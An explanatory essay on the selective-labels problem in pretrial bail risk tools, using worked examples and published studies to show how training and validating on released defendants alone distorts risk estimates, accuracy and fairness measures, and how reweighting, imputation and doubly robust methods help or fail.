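Release rates vary widely between types of defendant. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model on released defendants in New York City and used it to rank all defendants by predicted risk. Judges had released more than 90 percent of the people at the low end, where most defendants were, but only 48.5 percent of the riskiest 1 percent. If detained defendants would have missed court at a rate 20 percentage points higher than released defendants with the same predicted risk, a model trained only on released defendants would understate risk by less than two points at the low end and by about ten points at the top. Its scores would therefore be too close together.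 The real gap is unknown and probably varies.

### Two conditions that remove the error

The error disappears if judges release everyone in a group, or if q0 equals q1. Because judges jail some people, researchers who train on released defendants rely on q0 and q1 being equal for every type of defendant. They usually justify this with two assumptions, which Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) call exchangeability and positivity in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*.

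Exchangeability means that the data include every fact that influenced both the release decision and the person's chance of coming to court. Release is then effectively random among people with the same recorded facts, so the released can stand in for the detained. The data can safely omit facts that influenced only one of the two. For example, a judge's bad mood may put someone in jail, but it doesn't affect whether that person would have come to court. The data can also omit an illness that strikes a defendant a month later and may cause a missed date, because it had no part in the judge's decision.

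Positivity means that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. If judges jail everyone of a certain kind, q1 doesn't exist for that kind and the model has no outcomes to learn from. Rambachan and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that the chance of release never falls below some fixed minimum. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, a 2026 paper on whether algorithms can improve on human decisions, also requires both conditions for exact estimates. When judges see information that isn't in the data, it gives only a range of possible values.

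Researchers can check positivity by counting the released people of each kind, but they cannot check exchangeability from the same file because that would require q0. Coston and colleagues call exchangeability untestable, though they think it may be reasonable for the child-abuse hotline they study, where the recorded variables capture most of what the call workers use. It is harder to defend for bail, because the judge sees the defendant in person and may respond to things the file doesn't record.

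### What judges see that the data lack

The model that Kleinberg and colleagues built for New York City used age, the current charge and the criminal record. Judges also saw how defendants behaved and what they were wearing, usually the clothes they were arrested in. They knew all the charges, while the researchers had details only of the most serious one.

New York judges also received a release recommendation based on a local non-profit's six-item checklist. It covers whether the defendant has a phone, a local address, and full-time work or school, and whether they expect anyone to come to court to support them. It would therefore have reflected the support of the sister who promised to drive her brother to his hearings. Steging and Zbiegień note that judges in Pennsylvania typically have bail reports that contain much more than the public dataset.

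Judges also react to faces. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) gave an algorithm only the pixels of defendants' mug shots, and it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in whom judges jailed. Judges' reaction to faces violates exchangeability only if faces also help predict who misses court. If they don't, judges are treating some defendants unfairly, but this adds no error to the released-only estimate.

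Positivity fails most clearly where the law rules out release. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release. A model trained only on released defendants will still give them a risk score by extrapolating from people with other charges. That score could be badly wrong, and the data would contain no outcomes for these defendants to reveal the error.

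De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this kind of failure on calls to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first call about each of 47,305 children. A call worker decides whether to investigate, and the data show whether the child was later placed outside the home only if the call was investigated. The researchers altered the data so that every call with an estimated chance of investigation of 90 percent or less counted as both uninvestigated and harmless. A model trained on the remaining calls failed to identify the hidden ones as harmless. In the unaltered data, the model did give low risk scores to the calls that workers were almost certain to dismiss, and there were few such calls. The harm from a positivity failure therefore seems to depend on how many cases are hidden and how different they are from the rest.

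De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* that such a gap can arise even without a law, whenever experts find a kind of case easy and all decide it the same way. For bail, the training data would then be missing the defendants judges are most certain they should detain. In New York City, though, even the riskiest 1 percent were released almost half the time, so any gaps there are probably limited to particular charges or unusual combinations of facts.

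### The gang-tattoo example

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the problem of unrecorded information with an invented case. Judges can see whether a young defendant has a gang tattoo, but the dataset doesn't record it. People with this tattoo are much more likely to miss court, and judges never release them, so the released data includes only young people without one. A researcher who uses those outcomes for all young defendants assumes that those with tattoos behave the same way. If a court followed a tool built on this assumption and released all young defendants, they would miss many more court dates than the tool had predicted.

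Suppose group A has 100 young defendants. Sixty have no tattoo, and 20 percent of them miss court. The other 40 have a tattoo, and 40 percent of them would miss court if released. If only the defendants without tattoos are released, the estimate from released defendants is 20 percent, but 28 percent of the whole group would miss court if all were released.

Now suppose the court begins to record tattoos. If nothing else is missing, exchangeability holds, but positivity fails because judges have never released anyone with a tattoo. The model's estimate of 20 percent is now correct for people without tattoos, and the model has no outcomes for people with them. This is still an improvement, because a researcher can see that the data are missing. But collecting more facts about defendants does not reliably satisfy both conditions. Each new fact makes it more plausible that nothing important is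 missing, but it also divides defendants into narrower types, some of which judges may always detain.

The size of the error depends on the judges as well as the defendants. Suppose a second judge hears similar young defendants, ignores tattoos and releases 60 out of every 100 at random. These 60 would miss court at the true rate of 28 percent. A model trained on the first judge's cases would estimate 20 percent, one trained on the second judge's cases 28 percent, and one trained on equal numbers from both 24 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar comparison algebraically in a footnote. A tool that is accurate in one county could be wrong in the next, even if the defendants are the same, because the judges there act on different unrecorded facts.

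The example is deliberately extreme. Kleinberg and colleagues think the real bias in New York City is small. They base this mainly on comparisons between lenient and strict judges.

### Too little data and missing facts

Released-only data can also be sparse. Judges jail more people with long records, so fewer of their outcomes are observed. If exchangeability holds, those who are released are still typical of their type, and the estimate for them is uncertain but not biased. Suppose the true failure-to-appear rate for some type of defendant is 30 percent. With 20 released people of that type, the observed rate could easily fall between 10 and 50 percent. With 2,000, it would almost always fall between 28 and 32 percent.

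If most released people have short records, a formula with only a few terms will mainly fit them and may fit people with long records badly. Researchers can correct for this by reweighting, which means counting each released person in inverse proportion to the chance of release for someone with the same recorded facts. If judges release a quarter of the people with long records, each one released counts four times. Coston and colleagues suggest reweighting when data are limited or the model may have the wrong form.

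Reweighting does not reduce the error in group A. Judges released 60 of the 100 defendants, so each released person counts 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67, times. The 12 who missed court become 20, the 60 released become 100, and the rate is still 20 percent. For groups A and B together, the unweighted rate among released people is 22.5 percent (36 of 160) and the weighted rate is 22 percent, while the true rate is 26 percent. Weighting makes the overall estimate slightly worse here because it gives more influence to group A, whose estimate is too low.

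Steging and Zbiegień trained one set of models on the Pennsylvania cases using only defendants whose outcomes they considered real, and a second set on the same defendants with weights. The predictions were nearly identical. On a scale from −100 to 100, where zero is no better than guessing, their best type of model scored 11.41 without weights and 11.45 with them. Other treatments of the detained defendants, such as coding them all as missing court, changed the predictions considerably.

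Weights built from recorded facts can correct only for differences in recorded facts. The two sets of models would agree just as closely even if the detained people had been far more likely to miss court than released people with the same recorded facts, so their agreement doesn't show that selection matters little in Pennsylvania.

A medical simulation, in which the researchers knew every outcome, shows this more directly. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they test, and they choose whom to test partly by symptoms that the ECG does not show. A patient who is tested despite a normal ECG probably had worrying symptoms, so among tested patients a normal ECG can look like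 a sign of disease.

In the simulation, 70 percent of the disease did not show on the ECG, and testing depended strongly on the other symptoms. The researchers trained models on the tested patients and then checked how well the models ranked the untested ones. They scored each model by the chance that it ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

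| Training method | Score on untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG alone | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the true chance of testing, including the symptoms | 0.638 |

Without the symptoms, the models ranked patients in the wrong order more often than not, and weighting did not help. With the symptoms in the weights, the ranking was mostly right, although the finished model still used only the ECG to make predictions. When testing was random, the ranking did not reverse.

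Judges collect outcomes for the people they trust, whereas doctors collect them for the people they are worried about. A defendant with a long record who is released anyway probably had something in their favour, such as a job or a relative in court, so data on released people understate the risk associated with a long record. The simulation also suggests that if judges recorded why they released people, researchers could correct for this by using those reasons in the weights, even if the score itself never used them. Judges would still have to release some people of every kind.

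Kleinberg and colleagues argue that unrecorded information and small samples can only make an algorithm's predictions worse, so any advantage it shows over judges is an underestimate. That is reasonable for a test that uses only observed outcomes. It doesn't help a court that uses the score, because a young defendant in the tattoo example would still get an estimate of 20 percent when the true figure is 28 percent.

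### Whether the estimate is too low or too high

The direction of the error depends on why people stayed in jail. In the next table, group A still has a release rate of 60 percent and a failure-to-appear rate of 0.20 among released defendants. The only thing that changes is the rate at which detained defendants would have failed to appear if released.

| Would-be rate of the detained | True risk | Released-only estimate | Error |
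|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (worse than the released) | 0.28 | 0.20 | 8 points too low |
| 0.20 (the same) | 0.20 | 0.20 | none |
| 0.10 (better) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4 points too high |

Estimates of failure-to-appear risk based only on released defendants are too low if judges make good use of facts missing from the data. For example, a judge may release a man whose sister will drive him to court and jail another with the same record who has no one to drive him. The released defendants then come to court more often than the jailed ones would have. Most writing on selective labels focuses on this case.

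If judges detain almost at random among people who look alike on paper, the error is close to zero no matter how many they jail. Careless decisions therefore produce better training data than careful ones. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded factors that sway New York judges are mostly noise, which would make the error there small.

Judges may also be consistently wrong. If a judge distrusts people who seem nervous, and nervous people are more careful about court dates, the detained defendants would have appeared in court more often than the released ones, and a failure-to-appear estimate based on the released would be too high.

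In Liu and colleagues' account, the judge sets bail, and the defendant's ability to pay then determines whether anyone observes the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge who sets bail is in effect predicting both the defendant's risk and how much they can raise, and can be wrong about either. If the judge means to release a low-risk defendant but overestimates their savings, that person stays in jail.

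Many defendants seem to be detained because they cannot pay bail, though estimates of how many vary widely. Steging and Zbiegień cite a figure of about one-third of pretrial detainees. The Vera Institute's figure is about nine in ten, but it counts only felony defendants who spent the whole pretrial period in jail, so both may be right. In Philadelphia, more than half of pretrial detainees could have left for a deposit of $1,000 or less, according to a 2018 study by Stevenson cited in *Compounding Injustice* (2020). Of those held for more than three days, 60 percent faced non-violent charges and 28 percent only a misdemeanour.

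A minor charge is a poor guide to whether these people will attend court, though they are sometimes described as low-risk. In the North Carolina figures, people charged with misdemeanours missed court more often than people charged with felonies.

When money decides who is released, the estimated risk for detained people could be too high or too low. People who can't raise $1,000 may be less likely to have a car, a steady address or a working phone, and so may miss more court dates than people with the same record who paid. The estimate would then be too low even if no judge had used private information. Exchangeability therefore requires accounting for whatever kept a person in jail, including their bank balance, which court data seldom record.

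Judges release some defendants without bail and set bail for those they trust less, so a defendant who pays bail is often someone the judge had doubts about. Among people with bail set, the poor stay in jail and the better-off go home, but the two groups might attend court at similar rates if released.

Harris County's figures for June 2017 seem to support the view that people detained for lack of money would miss court more often if released, but time in jail may have caused some of those absences.

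In the cases that Jung and colleagues studied, 17 percent of all defendants were never released before trial, and about 16 percent of those released missed court.

| If this share of the 170 would have missed court | True rate for all 1,000 | Error in the released-only rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.9% | 1 point too high |
| 20%, like those who had bail set and got out | 16.6% | 0.7 points too low |
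| 40% | 20.0% | 4.1 points too low |

With only 17 percent in jail, the error in the average is modest even in the last row. But the error may be much larger for some kinds of defendant, and its direction may differ between them. Suppose two groups each have 40 percent of their members in jail and a 20 percent failure-to-appear rate among those released. In the first group, judges detained people for good reasons they never wrote down, and the group's true risk is 28 percent. In the second, people stayed in jail because judges misjudged what they could pay, and the true risk is 16 percent. A model trained only on released defendants gives both groups the same score.

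## Accuracy and fairness measured only on released defendants

A court usually tests its risk score by commissioning a validation study. Researchers can check the score only against the behaviour of released defendants, so the study leaves out detained defendants, as the training data does.

In the gang-tattoo example, a test on released defendants would show that 20 percent missed court, as the model predicted, and the court would wrongly conclude that the model was accurate for all young defendants.

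### Four measures of a risk score

Suppose judges release all 1,000 members of group A, and 250 of them miss court. A tool had flagged 400 of the 1,000 as high risk, and 150 of those 400 miss court.

The tool had flagged 150 of the 250 people who missed court, so its true positive rate is 60 percent. It had also flagged 250 of the 750 people who came to court, so its false positive rate is 33 percent.

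A tool is well calibrated if the rates it predicts match the actual rates. In group A, 37.5 percent of flagged people and 16.7 percent of unflagged people missed court, so the tool would be well calibrated for that group if it had predicted those rates.

The AUC (area under the curve), the ranking score used in the heart-disease simulation, is here the chance that a tool scores a random person who missed court above a random person who appeared, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 40 percent of such pairs in group A (0.60 × 0.67), the tool flags the person who missed court and not the one who appeared. It gives both people the same label in another 47 percent, half of which count, so the AUC is about 0.63. Researchers like this measure because it doesn't require them to choose a cut-off between low and high risk.

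### The same tool in a group that judges jail more often

Group B is identical to group A. It has 1,000 members, 250 of whom would miss court if released, and the tool flags 400 members, 150 of whom would miss court. But in group B, judges jail a random half of the flagged people. Of the 200 flagged people who are released, 75 miss court.

| Measure | True value in both groups | Group B, released people only | Group B, jailed people listed as appearing |
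|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 60% | 43% (75 of 175) | 43% (75 of 175) |
| False positive rate | 33% | 20% (125 of 625) | 39% (325 of 825) |
| Flagged people who missed court | 37.5% | 37.5% | 19% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

The tool treats the two groups identically, but it will appear to wrongly flag fewer people in group B than in group A if a researcher excludes jailed defendants, and more if the researcher includes them and relies on the court file, which shows no missed appearances for them.

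The judges in this example used no unrecorded information, so a model built only on released defendants would estimate everyone's risk correctly. The true and false positive rates are still wrong, because they depend on how many flagged and unflagged people are in the test data, and the judges detained only flagged people. Calibration is unaffected because the released flagged people are typical of all flagged people. For the same reason, a researcher could correct the two rates by counting each released flagged person twice, which restores them to 60 and 33 percent.

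That repair fails if judges are good at jailing the flagged people who would miss court. Suppose 100 of the 200 they jail would have missed court, instead of 75. Then only 50 of the 200 flagged people they release miss court, or 25 percent. A tool that correctly predicted 37.5 percent for the whole flagged group would seem to overestimate the risk. Counting each released flagged person twice would give a true positive rate of 50 percent instead of 60 percent.

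Detention can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose judges release everyone the tool flags, but notice something worrying about 50 of the 100 unflagged people who would miss court, and jail them. The tool's errors on those 50 people are left out of the evaluation, so its measured true positive rate rises to 75 percent (150 of 200) and its AUC to 0.71.

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, tested how much evaluating models only on selected cases distorts measures of accuracy and fairness. They used 7,414 personal loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 44.9 percent of them. Nobody knows whether the other applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated a funding decision and an outcome for everyone, based on patterns in the real data. They then trained several models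 as if they knew only the funded applicants' outcomes. Testing on funded applicants alone understated the gap in predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged and other regions for every method. It also overstated the AUC of the models that made no allowance for unfunded applicants, and of one method that reweighted the data. The simulated funding decisions depended only on recorded facts, so the test doesn't cover the harder case in which a lender or judge also uses information that isn't recorded.

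### The published accuracy of the Public Safety Assessment

Kentucky was the first place to use the PSA, in July 2013. DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *The Public Safety Assessment*, checked it against bookings from its first eighteen months there. They kept the 164,597 cases in which the defendant was released before the case ended and excluded the 75,662 (31.5 percent) in which the defendant was not. Among the released defendants, 14.8 percent missed court.

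These figures are old, but later studies use much the same method. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) analysed 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts, excluding people who stayed in custody throughout and people whose cases closed less than three days after release.

| PSA failure-to-appear score | Kentucky, all released | Kentucky, Black defendants | Kentucky, white defendants | New Mexico |
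|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 11.4% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 11.8% | 9.3% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.8% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 26.1% | 26.5% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 51.5% |
| AUC | 0.646 | 0.612 | 0.655 | 0.713 |

The risk of missing court rises with every step in the score, so the PSA does separate higher-risk released defendants from lower-risk ones. But even at the top score, about two-thirds of the Kentucky defendants came to every hearing. Based on the published rates, a court that flagged everyone with a 5 or 6 would have flagged about 28 percent of the released defendants who missed court and 13 percent of those who appeared.

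DeMichele and colleagues call an AUC between 0.64 and 0.70 "good", while Severson and colleagues call the same range "fair", though both cite the same 2013 benchmarks. Severson and colleagues also give Kentucky's AUCs as 0.67 to 0.70, but the Kentucky study reports 0.646 for missed court and at most 0.664 for its other outcomes.

The Kentucky figures may be too low or too high for all defendants. Judges already had the scores, so they may have jailed more of the people with high ones, which would lower the measured AUC, as in group B. They may also have jailed low-scoring people who worried them for other reasons. If those worries were justified, the measured AUC is too high.

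The same uncertainty applies to the comparison by race. The AUC was 0.043 lower for Black defendants than for white defendants in Kentucky. Different detention rates could account for some of that gap, since jailing half the flagged people in group B lowered the AUC by about 0.02 although the tool worked equally well in both groups. Checking this would require the detention rates by race and score. Detention seems less likely to explain the difference at score 1, where 11.4 percent of Black defendants and 6.7 percent of white defendants missed court, because judges usually release most people with low scores. DeMichele and colleagues conclude that the low scores understate the risk for Black defendants.

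The New Mexico study shows how hard it can be to determine which defendants were free before trial. Release logs were missing for at least 40.5 percent of cases statewide, and many of the others were handwritten or badly scanned. The researchers dropped four of the six districts that used the PSA, largely for this reason. In the remaining sample, a summary table lists only 83.4 percent of defendants as released before trial. If the other 16.6 percent were in jail, the analysis counts some appearances by defendants whom jail staff brought to court, though the figure may instead reflect gaps in the records. Race was missing for 64.6 percent of the sample, so Severson and colleagues did not test for racial differences.

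Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) likewise compares scores for arrests between 2016 and 2020 with outcomes among people who were released. A court also needs to know how accurate the scores are for people who stay in jail. California's law on pretrial tools, which Sacramento County Probation (2022) quotes in its own PSA study, requires counties to measure accuracy in assessing "the risk that an assessed person will fail to appear in court", and the people assessed include those who later stay in jail.

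Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found in their 2026 review that validation studies rarely discuss how their data were produced and very few report calibration. The AUCs they cite for six pretrial tools range from 0.64 to 0.73.

### Why a good AUC doesn't show that a tool beats a judge

An AUC above 0.5 means a tool ranks people better than chance, but a court deciding whether to rely on it needs to know whether it ranks them better than the judge does.

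In the version of group B where judges jail 200 of the 400 flagged people, 100 of those jailed would have missed court. If the court used the tool to choose 200 people instead, it would have to pick at random from the 400, since they all have the same label. It would jail about 75 people who would have missed court, so the judges do better. If the judges had picked 200 people at random from all 1,000, they would have jailed about 50 who would have missed court, and the tool would do better. The tool's true AUC is 0.63 in both cases.

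A validation study on released people cannot show whether a risk tool predicts better than judges do, because it leaves out the people judges detained. If a judge jails someone whom the tool rated low risk but who would have missed court, the study does not count the tool's error.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat a tool's accuracy and its advantage over judges as separate questions, and they describe the evidence on the second as mixed. In one comparison they review, published in 2025, the PSA's recommendations produced more false positives than judges deciding alone, although the outcome measured was new crime rather than failure to appear. The researchers who ran that comparison concluded that the PSA was unnecessarily harsh in recommending cash bail.

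### Adjusting a tool to make it fair

Many researchers consider a tool fair if it has equal true and false positive rates across groups, a condition called equalized odds. They can adjust a tool that fails this condition, for example by using a different cut-off for each group or changing some flags at random. But doing this with data only on released defendants can make a fair tool unfair.

In the example, the measured false positive rate is 33 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. An auditor who wants to equalize them might flag one in six of group B's unflagged people at random. This raises group B's measured rate to 33 percent, but its true rate, which counts everyone who would come to court if released, rises from 33 to 44 percent. If the auditor instead removes flags from group A until its measured rate is 20 percent, the true rates will be 20 percent in group A and 33 percent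 in group B. Either way, people in group B, which judges jailed more often, end up more likely to be falsely flagged than people in group A.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that this happens under fairly general conditions, and they give bail as one of their cases. If judges are strict with a group, they release mainly its members with low risk scores and jail many others who would also have come to court. Among all the members who would come to court if released, those actually released therefore have lower scores on average than those jailed. A cut-off that wrongly flags 20 percent of the released ones will wrongly flag a larger share of all those who would come.

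Judges probably do this to some extent in every group, since they prefer to release people who look safe. Kallus and Zhou show that the harm depends on how much the shift differs between groups. Suppose a tool's cut-offs are adjusted to be fair on the released data. If the shift is larger in one group across a range containing those cut-offs, the tool will be unfair to that group when a court uses it on everyone. Kallus and Zhou call the underlying difference "disparate benefit of the doubt".

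Kallus and Zhou illustrated the result with New York City's stop-and-frisk records, which show whether police found a weapon only for people whom officers stopped. They trained a model on these records to choose whom to search, and adjusted it to wrongly pick 11 percent of unarmed people in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population. The estimated rate stayed at 11 percent for white people but rose to 14 percent for Black people, 15 percent for Black Hispanic people and 20 percent for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that, within a precinct and racial group, the people police stop resemble everyone else in the other recorded facts. Police presumably don't stop people at random, so this assumption and the exact figures are doubtful.

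The same reweighting could correct a bail tool, because court files also record facts about jailed defendants. It requires exchangeability, which Kallus and Zhou consider reasonable in their examples because the decision-maker cannot see the outcome in advance. But a judge can break the assumption without seeing the outcome, by acting on a clue to it that is missing from the file.

Some well-known findings on fairness are subject to this uncertainty. Coston and colleagues (2021) also audited COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting new crimes, using data from Broward County, Florida. Its predictions for Black and white defendants differed by 0.194 on average, compared with at most 0.120 for simple models of similar accuracy. They note that the dataset omits people who stayed in jail and that they did not correct for this.

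Missing outcomes also affect what kind of fairness is possible. If two groups miss court at different rates, no realistic tool can be calibrated in both and also satisfy equalized odds. In Kentucky, 17.0 percent of released Black defendants and 14.3 percent of released white defendants missed court, but nobody knows how far apart the rates would be if every defendant had been released. Groups A and B both have a true rate of 25 percent, yet the rate among released people is 25 percent in group A and 22 percent in group B.

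### Fairness on recorded and on would-be outcomes

Court files create a different problem because they do record an outcome for jailed people. In 2020, Coston and colleagues distinguished fairness on observed outcomes (Y) from fairness on the outcomes people would have had without the intervention, which for bail means their outcomes if released, Y(1). A flagged person is a false positive on Y if the file lists them as appearing, and a false positive on Y(1) if they would have appeared after being released.

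Their example is a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Tutoring always works, but only boys attend because it clashes with the girls' sports practice. The tutored boys pass, so the model's correct warnings about them look like false alarms, and the model appears unfair to boys when it is judged on observed outcomes.

Jail has the same effect on a bail tool. Suppose a tool flags exactly the 250 people in each group of 1,000 who would miss court, and judges jail half of those flagged in group B and none in group A. The file lists the 125 jailed people as appearing, along with the 750 who came on their own. The tool therefore appears to have a false positive rate of 14 percent in group B (125 of 875) and zero in group A. An auditor relying on the file would reduce the flags in group B, whereas in the earlier example, an auditor using released people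 would increase them.

Coston and colleagues worked out when fairness on observed outcomes guarantees fairness on would-be outcomes. For the share of people who miss court, the bail version is simple. If nobody in jail ever has a recorded absence, then

recorded rate = would-be rate × share released among those who would miss court.

If two groups have the same recorded failure-to-appear rate, their rates would also be equal under full release only if judges release the same share of each group's defendants who would miss court. Coston and colleagues think such conditions are unlikely to hold in criminal justice or child welfare, where research suggests that officials intervene more often with some racial groups even at the same level of risk.

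Researchers used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County child-abuse hotline to compare two risk models. They trained one on recorded outcomes and the other on calls that nobody investigated, to estimate the risk without an investigation. The second model looked badly calibrated by race when they compared its predictions with recorded outcomes, because workers had investigated more of the calls about Black families and the investigations had lowered the chance of another referral. When they instead compared its predictions with estimates of what would have happened without an investigation, the model was well calibrated for both groups.

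That estimate relies on exchangeability, but another check does not. The researchers looked at children whom social workers later placed outside the home, who were presumably at high risk. If workers had investigated the half of calls that each model ranked riskiest, they would have caught 73 percent of these cases with the model of would-be risk, but only a little over half with the model trained on recorded outcomes.

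*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) showed how a tool can satisfy equalized odds on recorded outcomes and still miss more of the people who need help in one group than in another. In the paper's simulated school district, 40 percent of minority pupils and 20 percent of other pupils would fail without a tutor. The district had given tutors to 60 percent of the minority pupils who needed one and 40 percent of the other pupils who did. The tool flags 80 percent of the pupils recorded as failing in each group. If tutoring always works, these settings imply that the tool flags only 38 percent of the minority pupils who need a tutor, compared with 52 percent of the other pupils who need one.

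The gap grows as the intervention becomes more effective, and jail is close to the extreme because it prevents nearly every recorded missed court date. But a defendant whom the tool overlooks is more likely to go home, whereas an overlooked pupil goes without a tutor.

Mishler and colleagues also offer a correction that randomly changes some of an existing tool's flags, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and current flag. The method chooses the probabilities that minimize weighted errors while keeping the gaps between groups, measured on the outcomes people would have if released, within a limit the user sets. Estimating those outcomes for jailed people requires exchangeability and positivity. Studies of racial disparity in New York City's bail decisions have also had to estimate how jailed people would have behaved if released.

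Mishler and colleagues suggest that exchangeability is more plausible where the tool's output largely drives the decision, because the data then include the main reason for it. Judges often depart from the PSA's suggestions, so this argument is weaker for bail decisions. A court using the corrected tool would also have to enter each defendant's race and randomly change some of the flags, which a judge could find hard to justify to that person.

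## Filling in outcomes for detained defendants

The correction that Mishler and colleagues proposed requires an estimate of how each jailed defendant would have behaved if released. A researcher training a new score lacks the same information, and must either assign the jailed defendants a label or leave them out. Every option depends on an assumption about behaviour that nobody observed.

Suppose a court has 1,000 old cases. Eight hundred defendants had short criminal records. Judges released 720 of them, and 72 of those missed court. The other 200 had long records. Judges released 50 of them, and 20 of those missed court. Assume for now that the 230 detained defendants would have missed court at the same rate as released defendants with the same kind of record. Then if judges had released everyone, 10 percent of the short-record group and 40 percent of the long-record group would have missed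 court, or 16 percent overall.

| Treatment of the 230 jailed defendants | Short record | Long record | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the recorded label | 9% | 10% | 9.2% |
| Count every detention as a missed date | 19% | 85% | 32.2% |
| Drop them | 10% | 40% | 11.9% |
| Drop them and weight the released | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Copy the outcomes of similar released people | 10% | 40% | 16% |

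### Keeping, recoding or dropping the jailed defendants

The simplest method is to train on the court records as they are, with detained defendants counted as having appeared. This is correct only if all of them would have come to court on their own. In the example, it makes a long record seem to barely raise the risk of missing court, at 10 percent against 9 percent. The more heavily judges rely on a fact when deciding whom to jail, the more the recorded outcomes hide the connection between that fact and missing court.

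A researcher can instead label every detention as a missed date, which is correct only if everyone judges jailed would have missed court. The missed-date rate for defendants with long records then rises to 85 percent, but 150 of the 170 missed dates counted in that group never happened. A model trained on these labels mostly predicts whom judges jail. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang et al., 2026) describes the same practice in medicine. Doctors withdraw life support from some comatose patients, who then die, and researchers have counted those deaths as proof that the patients could not recover. The resulting models largely reflect when doctors stop treatment. With bail, the label also partly measures poverty, because many people are in jail only because they cannot afford to pay.

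Dropping the jailed defendants gives the correct failure-to-appear rate for each kind of record in the example, but the overall rate is too low because most of the dropped cases had long records. Steging and Zbiegień say this method assumes that the detained cases are a random sample of all cases. The overall rate requires that assumption, but the rate for each kind of record requires only exchangeability between detained and released defendants with that kind of record.

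Steging and Zbiegień consider two methods questionable for prediction: keeping the recorded label for detained defendants and counting detention as a missed court date. They suggest that researchers could still use the two as lower and upper limits to test how much a conclusion depends on the missing outcomes.

### Weighting the released defendants or copying their outcomes

Let e(x) be the chance that a judge releases someone with recorded facts x. A researcher can estimate it with a separate model, because the file shows the release decision in every case. Each released defendant then counts 1 ÷ e(x) times. With n defendants in all, and R and Y standing as before for release and the recorded label,

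estimated rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum of R × Y ÷ e(x).

In the example, the 72 missed dates among short-record defendants become 72 ÷ 0.9 = 80, and the 20 among long-record defendants become 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80. The total is 160 in 1,000, or 16 percent.

The weights become unstable when judges rarely release a certain kind of defendant. If judges release one in 100, that person counts 100 times, so in a file of 1,000 cases, one missed court date by that person would raise the estimated overall failure-to-appear rate by ten percentage points.

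Another method is to find the released people most similar to each jailed defendant and copy their outcomes. This requires a sensible measure of similarity, and there may be no obvious one. For example, it isn't clear whether a 19-year-old charged with theft is more similar to a 30-year-old charged with theft or to a 19-year-old charged with drug possession. The method also needs enough similar released people. Steging and Zbiegień used the 52 nearest cases, but judges in the example released only 50 people with long records, so at least two of the 52 would have short records.

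Combining the neighbours' outcomes by majority vote can understate the failure-to-appear rate. If 40 percent of a jailed man's neighbours missed court, the vote labels him as appearing. Voting would do this for all 150 jailed long-record defendants, and the long-record group's rate would be 10 percent, the same as with the court's labels. Giving each jailed defendant a label of 0.4 avoids the problem.

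Weighting and copying can't correct for unrecorded information. Suppose the judges noticed something that isn't in the file, and the 150 jailed long-record defendants would have missed court at a rate of 60 percent instead of 40. The true overall rate would then be 19 percent, but both methods would still give 16.

### Combining an outcome model with weights

Weighting relies on a good model of how judges decide. The researcher could instead build a model of how released defendants behave and apply it to everyone, which relies on that model being good. The doubly robust method, which Coston and colleagues recommend, combines the two and gives the right answer in large samples if either model is right. Let m(x) be the outcome model's estimate of the risk for a person with facts x. The doubly robust estimate is the average, over all defendants, of

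m(x) + R × (Y − m(x)) ÷ e(x).

A jailed defendant has R = 0 and contributes only the model's estimate. A released defendant contributes the model's estimate plus a correction, which is the difference between their actual and predicted outcomes, multiplied by their weight.

Suppose the outcome model is crude and gives everyone a 12 percent risk. It predicts 86.4 missed dates among released short-record defendants, who missed 72, and 6 among released long-record defendants, who missed 20. After weighting, the corrections are −16 and +56, or 40 extra missed dates per 1,000 defendants. Adding these four percentage points to 12 percent gives the correct 16 percent. If the outcome model is right but the researcher wrongly assumes that judges release everyone at the average rate of 77 percent, the corrections are zero and the estimate is still 16 percent.

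| Outcome model | Chances of release | Outcome model alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Wrong | Right | 12% | 16% | 16% |
| Right | Wrong | 16% | 11.9% | 16% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The doubly robust method protects against a badly built model, but not against missing information. If the judges based their decisions on information outside the file, its estimate is also 16 percent when the true figure is 19 percent.

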